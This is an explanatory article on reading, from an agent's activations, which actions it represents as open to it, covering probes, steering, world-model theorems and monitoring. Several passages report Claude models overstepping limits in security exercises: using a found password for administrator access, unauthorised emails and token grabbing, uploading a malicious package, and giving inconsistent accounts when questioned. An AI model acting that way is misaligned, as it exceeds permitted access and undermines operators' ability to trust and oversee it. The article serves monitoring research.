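# Reading which actions an AI agent internally represents as open to it

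## What it means for an action to be open to an agent, and how activations are read

An AI agent is a program that works in steps, receiving an observation and picking an action at each one. In most current agents, a language model picks the action, and researchers can record the numbers the model computes along the way, called activations. They can often predict an agent's next action from these activations. It is less clear whether activations also carry information about the other actions the agent could take. Operators want this information because it might warn them of a dangerous action before the agent chooses it.

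Suppose a company has an agent working on a faulty sales report. The agent has an email tool, a shell (a program that runs typed commands), and read-only access to a customer database. Twenty steps ago, it opened a file where someone had left the administrator's password for the database server. Its last query did not return the figure it needs, and it is about to act again.

"What can this agent do next?" has at least five answers. The actions it is able to take depend on the machines, for example on whether the password still works and which files the shell can write to. The actions it is allowed to take depend on the rules its operator has set. The actions it represents as possible are those its activations carry information about, whether or not it ever takes them. The actions it considers are those it also compares with others before acting. The action it chooses is the one recorded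 in the log.

| Action | In fact possible | Permitted | Represented as possible | Considered | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the database | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Email a supervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Log in with the password | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Edit its own configuration | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

These entries describe one possible situation for an imaginary agent. An engineer could check the "possible" column by testing the server and the "permitted" column by reading the rules, and the log shows what the agent chose. No evidence outside the model can establish what it represented or considered. The log-in row is the one that should worry an operator. The agent queries the database as it should, so the log looks clean, but its context contains the means of a break-in and its activations represent a break-in as an option open to it. The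 configuration row would raise a false alarm, because the file is write-protected and an attempt to edit it would fail.

The actions possible for a real agent can differ from those described to it and those it is permitted to take. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security exercises. The agent was told in every prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open each time, so the possible actions differed from the described ones. In its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company. It then assumed that the target was part of the exercise because the exercise network could reach it, and so treated a possible action as a permitted one.

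In the incident with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model instead acted on an option that did not exist. The task was impossible, and the model issued a command to abort it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the command failed because of a fault in the test software, and the model tried to give up seven more times. Later it found a file listing a password on a third party's machine and used the password to gain administrator access, so the log-in row is plausible. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company on milder cases with the same model, including unauthorised emails and "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" in internal pilot use.

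### Affordances

Psychologists call possibilities of this kind "affordances", a noun James J. Gibson made up for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book, Gibson wrote that an affordance "points both ways, to the environment and to the observer". For example, a surface affords sitting if it is flat, level, rigid, wide enough and about knee-high. Knee height differs between a child and an adult, so whether a surface is a seat depends on the sitter's measurements as well as its own.

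Later writers have kept this double dependence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of an apple, which affords eating to most humans but not to cats. It also describes the first published experiment on the idea, in which Warren (1984) asked people whether they could climb stairs of various heights. Their judgements were correct and varied with the length of their legs. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) brought the concept into reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward, and gives the example of water, which affords swimming to a fish but not to a land animal. It formally defines an affordance as a set of state-action pairs in which the action achieves its intended result. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) illustrates the same definition with a robot hand. When the hand is next to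 a block, the command to pick it up puts the block in the gripper, so picking up is an affordance. From across the room, the same command closes an empty gripper, so picking up is not an affordance there.

A software agent's affordances depend on its tools, its accounts and what it has read, much as affordances in Gibson's examples depend on the body. A file containing a password gives a log-in affordance to an agent with a shell and a network connection, but not to one that can only summarise documents. If the administrator changes the password, the first agent loses this affordance, even though the agent itself has not changed.

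Gibson also insisted that an affordance does not depend on the observer's needs. A postbox always affords posting a letter, whether or not anyone attends to it, whereas Gibson's predecessor Kurt Koffka had held that it invites a letter only when a person has one to post. Gibson also insisted that observers can get affordances wrong. Someone who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway walks into it. In a well-known experiment, many crawling infants patted a sheet of glass laid over a drop but would not go out on it, although it would have held them.

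So the original theory already distinguished "possible" from "perceived as possible". Psychologists have since added something close to "considered". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that a typical situation contains thousands of affordances, most of which nobody notices (a chair affords crawling under), and that some researchers call the few relevant ones that an agent does notice "invitations". The parallel with AI agents is limited because Gibson thought that animals perceive affordances directly, with no internal representation in between. He would probably have disliked the phrase "represented option". Anyone who looks for options in a network's activations is following the cognitive scientists who adopted Gibson's word but dropped that part of his theory.

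From here on, "option" means an action open to an agent at a given moment. Reinforcement-learning papers also use the word for a skill carried out over many moves, but "multi-step skill" is a clearer name for that.

### How a language-model agent runs

A language model only takes in a text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A developer turns the model into an agent by writing a second program around it.

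The text begins with a fixed prompt scaffold containing the agent's role, descriptions of its tools and the format in which it should reply. The task comes next. The model usually writes some reasoning and then a tool call, which is structured text such as the name of the email tool followed by an address and a message. The surrounding program recognises the tool call, runs the tool and pastes the result into the text, and the model continues. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed, this alternation of reasoning and tool calls ran for roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work without any human turn.

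*ESI-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning in simulated 3D scenes, uses a simple version of the loop. At each step the model receives the question, its current view, the history of its actions and observations, and the complete list of actions, and must pick one. The program matches the model's output to the nearest valid action. If nothing matches, the program prompts the model once more, and after a second failure the agent stays where it is and loses the step. An episode ends when the model answers or after 30 steps.

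A list of this kind makes the agent's options easy to count, but it also puts them in the prompt, so a classifier that seems to detect options in the activations may be detecting only the words of the list. An agent with a shell, by contrast, can type any command, and its instructions don't mention most of what it could do. In the sales example, the log-in depends on a shell, a reachable server and a line in a file, and a model would have to combine all three for its activations to represent the log-in as a possibility.

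Agents trained by reinforcement learning in games or robotics are usually simpler. A network receives the state of the world and outputs a score or probability for each of a fixed set of actions. Khetarpal and colleagues point out that the standard algorithms assume that every action is available in every state. An agent with a wall to its left can still choose "move left", but it stays where it is.

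### What activations are, and how researchers read them

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. For each token in the text, a transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, that every layer adds to. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* defines it as the sum of the outputs of all earlier components at that token, and later components take their input from it. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) recorded 62 vectors of 5,376 numbers each from Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, all at the last token before the model's answer.

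No one can read 5,376 numbers by eye. The commonest instrument is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from the vector. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, wanted to know whether a model was going to call a tool. Their probe computes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

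where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted probability of a tool call. The product $\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}$ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ until the predictions fit the labels, which are 1 for runs with a tool call and 0 for runs without. Geometrically, $\mathbf{w}$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a given activation lies along it. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and token position, since a fact may be easy to read in the middle of the network and hard to read at the start.

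Probes are usually graded by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly drawn positive case above a randomly drawn negative one. Suppose a probe scores ten runs in which the agent called a tool and ten in which it did not. Pairing each run of one kind with each run of the other gives 100 pairs, and if the tool-calling run scores higher in 93 of them, the AUROC is 0.93. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC does not depend on how common positive cases are, which makes it convenient for comparing probes. It can mislead when a probe is used as an alarm, because if only one step in ten thousand is harmful, most of the alarms can be false even when the AUROC is excellent.

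A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that moves around a grid described in text. When the agent makes a bad move, it may have represented its position wrongly, its preferences may have favoured a bad square, or both may have been right but the available information did not determine the move. In the last case, a probe for position would read the position correctly but would not help predict the action.

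To find out whether a direction matters, researchers push on it. They call this steering. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average activation over runs with a tool call, $\mu_+$, and the average over runs without one, $\mu_-$, and subtracted:

$$\mathbf{v} = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}, \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the model's activation in a new run, $\mathbf{h}'$ is the activation that replaces it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards a tool call and a negative one pushes away from it. The researchers tried strengths of 4, 8 and 12 in most settings, and up to 30 for one model and benchmark where the activations were already much larger. They counted how often the action flipped in 100 held-out runs. As a check, they pushed along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, and no action flipped. Zur, Geiger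 and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, built steering vectors in the same way from 500 texts that ended in one answer and 500 that ended in another.

Steering adds something that the model did not compute in that run, and a large enough addition will change the behaviour of almost any network. In activation patching, a gentler method, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies the activations at one place from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, those activations carried information that the output depended on. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, used an intervention of this type on sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". A reader first takes the deer to be what the man hunted and then has to give that up. Ding found that the abandoned reading keeps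 influencing what a model predicts afterwards, and traced this influence to the activations at "the deer", which the model had computed before it reached "ran". Replacing those activations removed almost all of the influence in the models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. For the sales agent, one would run it once with the password in the file and once with a random string there, then swap the activations at that line and check whether the probability of a log-in changes.

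All of these methods require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. Sparse features do not. Here the researcher trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \sum_i a_i \mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \text{with nearly every } a_i = 0$$

The training uses no labels. Afterwards, someone reads the texts on which a given direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ is active and tries to name what they have in common. Often there is a plausible name, such as "passwords" or "legal language". Anthropic experimented with such features as a practical tool in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. They are attractive for studying an agent with a shell because nobody can list its options beforehand. However, a plausible name does not show that a feature represents an option rather than just a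 topic in the text.

### The labelling problem

A probe learns to predict whatever its labels mark. An agent's log already records the actions it chose, so researchers can label each step with the action that followed, without separate annotation. Esakkiraja and colleagues sorted their runs by whether the model went on to call a tool. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used moves in a navigation task as labels. Its best probe predicted the next move of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Most published probes of agents measure the agent's choice in this way.

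The log has no entry for the log-in that never happened, and the researcher cannot count the missing entry as a negative label. The log would be the same whether the agent represented the log-in and passed over it or never connected the password with the server. Sion describes the same difficulty at a fork in a path. An agent that turns left may have weighed two routes, repeated a stored response to a familiar scene, or followed a local rule, and an observer cannot tell which from the turn alone.

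Sion's results show how much harder it is to find an untaken option in a model's activations than a taken one, even when the experimenter has built the world and knows the right answer. Gemma had to choose between two routes through a small network of states. A linear probe on the activations just before the answer recovered the chosen action with an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00, depending on the layer. To test the unchosen route, Sion built pairs of worlds in which the choice stayed the same and only the continuation of that route changed, then checked whether a probe could tell which continuation was the right one. When only the activations just before the answer could reveal the difference, accuracy was 0.521, against 0.5 for guessing. The method did work for the chosen route, whose continuation it identified with an accuracy of 0.756. When the activations at the candidate labels could differ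 as well, accuracy on the unchosen route rose to 0.703, so it would be wrong to conclude that Gemma represents nothing about the route it does not take.

Researchers have four substitutes for the missing label, and each one labels something slightly different from a represented option.

The most direct way to get labels is to change which actions are available. The experimenter gives the model similar requests with and without a suitable tool and uses the tool's presence as the label. Esakkiraja and colleagues used two benchmarks that suit this method. In one, When2Call, each example has a set of tool definitions, which may be empty, and in about 17% of examples the correct response is that the available tools cannot do the job. For the sales agent, the experimenter would plant a working password in half of the runs. But the label then describes the agent's actual situation, which may differ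 from how the agent represents it. The prompt also changes, so a probe could succeed just by detecting a password-like string. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) partly avoids this by using problems that each contain two correct paths and a decoy, with no points in common. It compares how much information the activations carry about the correct path the model did not take with how much they carry about the decoy. In a small world with only two states, though, a probe that detects the chosen state also identifies the other by elimination. Sion ran into this problem in an earlier version of the experiment.

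An easier method is to list some actions, give each a letter, and compare the model's scores for the letters. This yields a number for every action on the list, including those the agent would never take. Sion determined Gemma's choices this way, using only the scores for "A" and "B". Even in this simple setting the method was imperfect, because the model's top-ranked token was neither letter in 471 of 4,800 worlds. In some of them it was "To", the start of a sentence that the forced choice cut off.

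A deeper objection to forced choice is that the scores measure preference. An agent that represents the log-in but rejects it as forbidden will give it a probability near zero, and so will an agent that represents it as impossible. A monitor would need to distinguish these two agents, but can't do so from the probabilities. Listing "log in with the administrator's password" also puts the option into the agent's context, so the researcher can no longer find out whether the agent already represented it.

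Sampling doesn't require a list of possible actions. The researcher stops the agent at some point, lets it continue many times from there, and records where the continuations go. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), by Eric Bigelow and colleagues, applies this method to ordinary text. They generate one answer and, for each token in it, find the other tokens that had a fair probability. They substitute each of these, generate a batch of continuations from that point, and use a language model to extract the final answer from each continuation. Weighting the answers by the probability of the tokens that led to them gives a distribution over outcomes at each token, and at some tokens this distribution shifts abruptly. Zur and colleagues report that analysing a single answer this way takes on the order of millions of tokens, so they trained a linear probe to predict the distribution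 from the residual stream. Once trained, the probe would make most of the sampling unnecessary.

Sampling has already corrected a false impression of an agent. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents broke off its attack when it realised that the systems were real, but when the company re-ran the model from points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs. Samples still show only what the agent chooses, however, so an option that it represents and always rejects will never appear. Rare options will usually be missed too. If the agent would log in once in a thousand runs, the chance that 100 samples contain no log-in is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. An option can also appear in a sample when the agent did not represent it at the moment of interest, because the agent came up with it later in the continuation. And since shell commands have effects, every re-run needs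 a copy of the agent's whole environment.

The last substitute is to ask the agent. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) does this on a large scale for household tasks such as heating an object and putting it in its place. At each state, the researchers ask the model an average of 26 questions, such as where it is, what it is holding, where it last saw an object it still needs, and what its next sub-goal is. They can mark the answers against the record of the episode. This works well for facts about the situation, but for options it has the same problem as the forced choice, because a question about the password draws attention to the password. The model also computes its answer afresh after the question. As Sion notes, it may report that another path exists without having simulated that path while it was deciding.

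A model's answers can also vary with things that should be irrelevant. When Anthropic asked follow-up questions of Claude Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, its replies were inconsistent, and it was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see them. Anthropic had at first reported that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The company now regrets making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

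## The view that a capable agent must represent what it can do

An agent that succeeds at many different tasks in one environment must know a lot about what its actions do there. Several researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, have proved theorems based on this intuition. If the theorems covered agents like the one with the sales report, an operator could be sure, before anyone trained a probe, that a capable agent carries information about its options. The proofs show that the behaviour of a sufficiently competent agent contains such information, but not that its activations at a given step contain a list of options, or where a probe would find one.

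### Affordances as state-action pairs

Khetarpal and colleagues test whether an action achieves its intended result by comparing two probability distributions. The intent $I_a(s)$ is a distribution over the states that should follow action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ is the distribution that does follow. The action meets its intent to within $\epsilon$ if

$$d\big(I_a(s),\,P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \epsilon$$

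where $d$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. An affordance set consists of state-action pairs for which this condition holds.

An agent that can move left, right, up or down in an empty three-by-three grid has 36 state-action pairs. If the intent is to change position, 12 pairs fail because the agent runs into a wall, and the other 24 form the affordance set. If the intent is to move left, only 6 pairs qualify, one for the action "left" in each cell outside the left-hand column. If the floor is slippery and every move fails one time in five, the distance between intended and actual result is 0.2 even in open space. With $\epsilon = 0.3$ the two sets are unchanged, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$ both are empty.

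So the affordances depend on a list of intents and a tolerance, and a person usually chooses both. For the sales agent, someone would have to name "obtain an administrator session" as an intent before the log-in could count as one of its affordances.

Khetarpal and colleagues wanted these sets for planning. A planner that pretends each action does exactly what it should can skip much of the work of modelling the environment, at the price of some reward. They prove a limit on the price:

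$$\lVert V^{*} - V^{\pi_I} \rVert_\infty \;\le\; \frac{2\,\epsilon\,\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$V^{*}$ is the long-run reward of the best policy from a given state, and $V^{\pi_I}$ is that of the planner's policy. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step, and the discount $\gamma$ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Here $\epsilon$ is the largest mismatch over all pairs, measured as the full sum of differences rather than half of it. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the loss is at most 1.8, while the most that any policy could collect is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same mismatch gives a limit of 198 against a maximum of 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. In a second theorem, about planners that learn from data, a smaller affordance set needs less data because it leaves fewer policies to choose between,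 but it may also describe the environment less accurately.

Here the designer gives the planner the set of available actions, so none of this concerns what an ordinary agent represents. The set can even stay permanently outside the network. In *Cracking the Code of Action*, Cherif, Kondrup and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model write a program that takes a screenshot of a web page and returns the places worth clicking. Their reinforcement-learning agent has 4,096 possible actions, and the program gives zero probability to those it doesn't select. Early in training, this made the agent more than ten times as efficient in its use of experience. The program works with intents such as "click on a tab", so the agent's network has to learn which tab the instruction requires but not what is clickable.

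### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

The claim about what agents must know comes from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which first circulated as *General agents need world models*. The paper defines a world model as a set of estimates $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Anyone who has these estimates and a list of intents can work out the affordance set, so a theorem about world models also applies to options.

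Their agent receives a goal and the history so far, and returns one action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The length of the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. The environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, the agent sees all of it, and some series of actions leads from any state to any other. Under these conditions the agent's policy determines a world model whose error is limited:

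$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose a robot arm picks up a block 70% of the time, and the observer wants to find this number without watching the arm. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: press the left button and then succeed in at most $r$ of ten attempts, or press the right button and then succeed in more than $r$. The first button press commits it to one bet. For $r = 6$, the chance of more than six successes is 0.65, so a competent robot presses the right button. For $r = 7$, the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so it presses the left one. The observer can infer the 70% success rate from this switch at seven out of ten. More attempts give a finer scale. A less competent robot may switch somewhat early or late,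 which causes the error in the estimate.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents did not meet the competence condition, because each failed completely on some goals. The average error of the recovered probabilities still shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the depth of goals that an agent handled well on average.

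The theorem does not extend to agents that only pursue goals they must reach with their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is, and Richens and colleagues prove that nothing useful about the probabilities can be learned from its choices. The theorem also does not guarantee that an agent represents rare outcomes. For an outcome with a probability of 0.01, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$ may be wrong by up to 0.015, so it could treat the outcome as impossible and still satisfy the theorem.

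Refusals are a bigger problem for a monitor. The proof assumes that the agent tries to win every bet, including bets about logging in with someone else's password. A language model that refuses such goals fails them all, so $\delta$ is 1 and the proof no longer limits the error, even though the model may have learned that the password would work. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can have a good world model and still fall short of their standard of competence, for instance because of planning errors, and a probe might then find what their procedure misses. The assumption about moving between states also fails for irreversible actions, including some of those that operators worry about most. For example, no series of actions can restore a deleted database that has no backup.

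*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two other assumptions by extending the theorem to agents that choose at random, as language models do when a program samples their tokens, and to agents that see only part of their environment. For random agents, $\delta$ must be below one half, because an agent that always tosses a coin between the two bets has at least half the best possible chance of winning, yet its choices reveal nothing about the chance of success. Simpler bets also suffice, such as one success against three failures in a row. If an optimal agent prefers the three failures, the chance of success is at most about 0.32.

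Cifuentes points out that, oddly, the result for partial observation holds even if all states look the same to the agent. The goals in the proof refer to the true states, and after the first move the agent can do no better than wander at random until the required events have happened, so it uses its knowledge only to choose the first move. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, even an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world.

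### A model of the afforded actions only

A full world model covers every action in every state, most of which an agent will never need. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Richens and six colleagues prove a version for the afforded actions alone. They also relax the standard of competence. For each task, they take the difference between the best achievable chance of success and the agent's own, which they call regret. For a task drawn at random, the chance that regret exceeds $\zeta$ must be below $\delta$. The agent's policy then encodes a partial world model, with

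$$\Pr\!\left(|\hat{P}-P| \ge \phi+\epsilon\right) \le \frac{\rho^{\,n\epsilon}}{1-\rho}, \qquad \phi = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta}{n(1-\zeta)}}, \qquad \rho = 2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

Here $\phi$ is the characteristic size of the error. With a regret of 0.1, it is about 0.17 for $n = 10$ and 0.055 for $n = 100$. The theorem calls $n$ the depth of the task, but in the proof $n$ is the number of attempts in the bet and the depth is $2n+1$. Even an error of 0.17 therefore requires an agent that is reliable on tasks with 21 sub-goals, and an error of 0.055 requires one that is reliable on tasks with 201.

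The first formula bounds the probability that the error exceeds $\phi$ by more than $\epsilon$. If $\delta = 0.01$, then $\rho$ is about 0.2, and for $n = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$ the probability is at most 0.0004. For $n = 10$ the bound is 0.56. The proof treats overestimates and underestimates separately, so strictly both bounds should be doubled, and the second is then uninformative because it exceeds 1. The formula also assumes that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent, but real agents' failures are likely to cluster. For example, an agent that wrongly takes a password to be invalid will lose every bet about that log-in.

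More important for reading options, the theorem does not show whether the agent can tell afforded actions from other actions. The researcher specifies the set of afforded actions as an input, and the theorem concerns what the agent knows about their results.

The same paper's experiments address a separate question, whether a list of affordances helps a planner. The task is to move coloured blocks close together on a simulated table. A language model predicts the result of each action, and a search program uses the predictions to look for a good sequence. In the full-model condition, the search may try any action. In the partial-model condition, the language model first proposes the afforded actions, guided by written rules (for example, a block is movable only if nothing is on top of it), and the search tries only those. In a third condition, an ordinary program supplies the correct affordances.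 The search had a budget of four simulations, and the figures for three blocks are averages over four runs.

| Model used for the search | Search score | Simulations needed | Language-model calls | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.0 | More than 4 | 40 | More than 10 |
| Partial model, affordances from the language model | 3.75 | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| Partial model, correct affordances | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |

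The full model never completed the task. With seven blocks, the partial model's policy earned an average reward of 0.21 in the simulator and the full model's earned −0.84. The partial model did better because it had fewer action sequences to search. If a task requires one particular sequence of five actions, having 20 actions available at each step gives 3.2 million sequences to try, while having three affordances per step gives 243. If the list of affordances omits a necessary action, the search can never succeed, so the paper adds a correction that occasionally tries actions from outside the list.

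These savings give some reason to expect training to favour networks that narrow down their options internally. But the language model in the experiment wrote its affordances as text because the prompt asked for them, and the experiment did not examine its activations.

### From choices to activations

Richens and colleagues conclude that a world model "must be encoded in the activations" of any sufficiently capable agent, because its policy is a function of its activations. This is true only in a sense that leaves a probe little to detect. Their procedure runs the agent on many goals and records one action from each run. In the robot arm example, the 70% appears only in where the answers switch from the right button to the left. A robot could store those answers in a table, with "right" for every $r$ from 0 to 6 and "left" from 7 to 10. The observer would recover the 70% from this robot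 too, although the number appears nowhere in the table and the robot never computes it.

The same holds for the sales agent. The theorem does not imply that the agent's activations represent anything about the log-in while it is working on its next database query. A fully competent agent has to choose well only when someone gives it a goal for which the log-in matters. Until then, its knowledge of the log-in can stay in the network's weights, where a probe on activations will not find it.

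Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, set a stricter standard because a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and they see no point in crediting it with a model of the game. They define a network as containing a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps its activations to a simplified description of the world. The network has learned this model only if no equally simple function gets the same description directly from the input. This condition excludes more than one might expect, because raw counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of geography and social relations. Li and colleagues consider only the current state of the world and leave the effects of actions to later work, so their standard does not yet cover which actions are open to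 an agent.

Theorists could reasonably reply that the number of possible goals grows so fast with depth (doubly exponentially, as Cifuentes notes) that no network could store a separate answer for each. A network must therefore share computations between goals, and an estimate of what each action does is an obvious one to share. Networks trained on the puzzle game Sokoban and on path-finding provide some direct evidence of this. The reply makes it likely that capable networks compute the effects of some actions at some point, but the argument about storage is not part of the proofs. It also doesn't establish which layer or token to examine, or whether the network computes anything about actions that its current goal does not require.

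Training does not always teach an agent which actions it can take. In *Visual Semantic Planning using Deep Successor Representations*, Zhu, Gordon and colleagues (2017) put agents in simulated kitchens with about 80 actions each. Many actions fail in a given situation (an agent cannot put a tomato into a closed fridge), and the agents had to discover this by trying. An agent trained with A3C, then a leading reinforcement-learning method, did not learn to filter out the useless actions. It completed 4% of the hard tasks, the same as an agent choosing at random from all the actions, while an agent choosing at random from only the valid actions completed 36%. The A3C agent was far from competent, so its failure does not contradict the theorems, but the gap between the two random agents shows how much knowing the valid actions helps.

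Zhu and colleagues had more success with a successor representation, a network that predicts which features of the situation an action will lead to in the long run. They let it act at random for 10,000 episodes, with a reward of +1 for each action that worked and −1 for each that did not. It then predicted, with an AUROC of 0.91, whether an action would work. The network computes the expected reward as a weighted sum of its internal features, as a linear probe would, but its features and weights developed together. So a network can represent which actions are possible if that is what its training rewards. Because this network receives the action as part of its input, it evaluates one given action at a time and need not hold a list of possible actions.

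In a more recent experiment, agents did well without learning this distinction. Designers of game-playing agents often use a mask, a rule outside the network that removes invalid actions before the agent picks one. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) trained agents with and without masks in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, and in a small dungeon where the agent has to open doors. The masked agents scored well, but their internal features were nearly the same whether or not an action such as descending a staircase was valid, with a correlation of about 0.8 or higher. When the researchers removed the mask, the best masked agent's score in Craftax fell from 45.6 to −0.9, and scores in the dungeon fell from 0.9–1.0 to 0.1–0.3.

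A probe could still find a direction despite the correlation of 0.8, but the collapse shows that the agents were not using one. The network was competent only with its mask, which contained the information about what was possible. A theorem about the system's choices would apply to the network and mask together, but a probe reads only the network. Language-model agents get similar outside help whenever the surrounding program rejects malformed tool calls or matches the model's output to the nearest valid action.

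An agent trained without a mask in Craftax, by contrast, is rarely on a staircase at first, so it learns that descending is useless. Because all situations share the same weights, it learns this for staircases too. Within 50 million frames, the probability of descending while on a staircase fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001. Anyone who judged the agent's options by its action probabilities would have missed this action, even though it was available and the agent would need it later. The agent eventually recovered and scored 43.9. Its features also came to separate staircases from other places, but Zabounidis and colleagues attribute this to the suppression of the action rather than to the agent learning when the action is valid.

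To fix this, they kept the mask during training and added small outputs to the network that predict whether each action is valid. The correlation fell to about 0.4, the predictions were 99% accurate, and the best agent scored 43.2 with its own predictions in place of the mask. This produces a readable set of options inside an agent, but it requires the correct answer for every action in every training state. A game's rules can supply these answers. For an agent with a shell, someone would first have to write down which of all possible commands would work.

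## The view that networks represent several options at once

The theorems infer an agent's knowledge from its choices. Other researchers have examined networks' activations directly, and several report that these represent more than one possible course of action before the network chooses one. If the same were true of the sales agent, a monitor might detect the log-in as an option before the agent chose it. The evidence comes from puzzles, small graphs, board games and rhyming verse, and it is strongest where researchers could examine single decisions.

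### Two reaches in the premotor cortex

Neuroscientists reached this view first. Cisek and Kalaska (2005), in *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex*, recorded cells in a monkey brain area that prepares arm movements. The monkey saw two possible targets to reach for, and a later cue, unrelated to position, identified the correct one. Of the cells tuned to direction, 43% fired if one of the two targets lay near their preferred direction. Across the population, this produced two sustained signals at once, one for each reach. After the cue, the signal for the correct target grew and the other died down. The activity also predicted which target the monkey would choose, including when it chose wrongly.

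These signals come from averages over many trials. If a monkey plans a reach to the left on some trials and to the right on others, the average can show both plans even if the monkey never makes both at once. Cisek and Kalaska checked for this, but Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, used simulated data to show that the check fails if the monkey usually favours the same target. They then recorded from the same area with 96 electrodes at once, enough to read the plan on each trial. Averaging their recordings reproduced the two signals, but on single trials the activity nearly always matched one reach or the other.

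Dekleva and colleagues scored the activity from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembled both plans together. In simulations of a brain that holds both plans, 84% of the activity for one monkey and 87% for the other scored above 0.2. In the real recordings, only 6% and 3% did, not much more than the 3% and 1% when the monkey had seen a single target. The dispute has continued since, and *Action planning and control under uncertainty emerge through a desirability-driven competition* argues from people's reaching movements that the brain prepares several plans in parallel. Averaging over many runs of an artificial network creates the same ambiguity.

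### Routes in a Sokoban agent

Researchers can record every activation of an artificial network on every run, so they can study single decisions without averaging. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent this way as it plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid with walls. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent's designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure, and it learned from reward alone over 250 million moves. Its network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move, and each pass is called a "tick". Every layer has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square.

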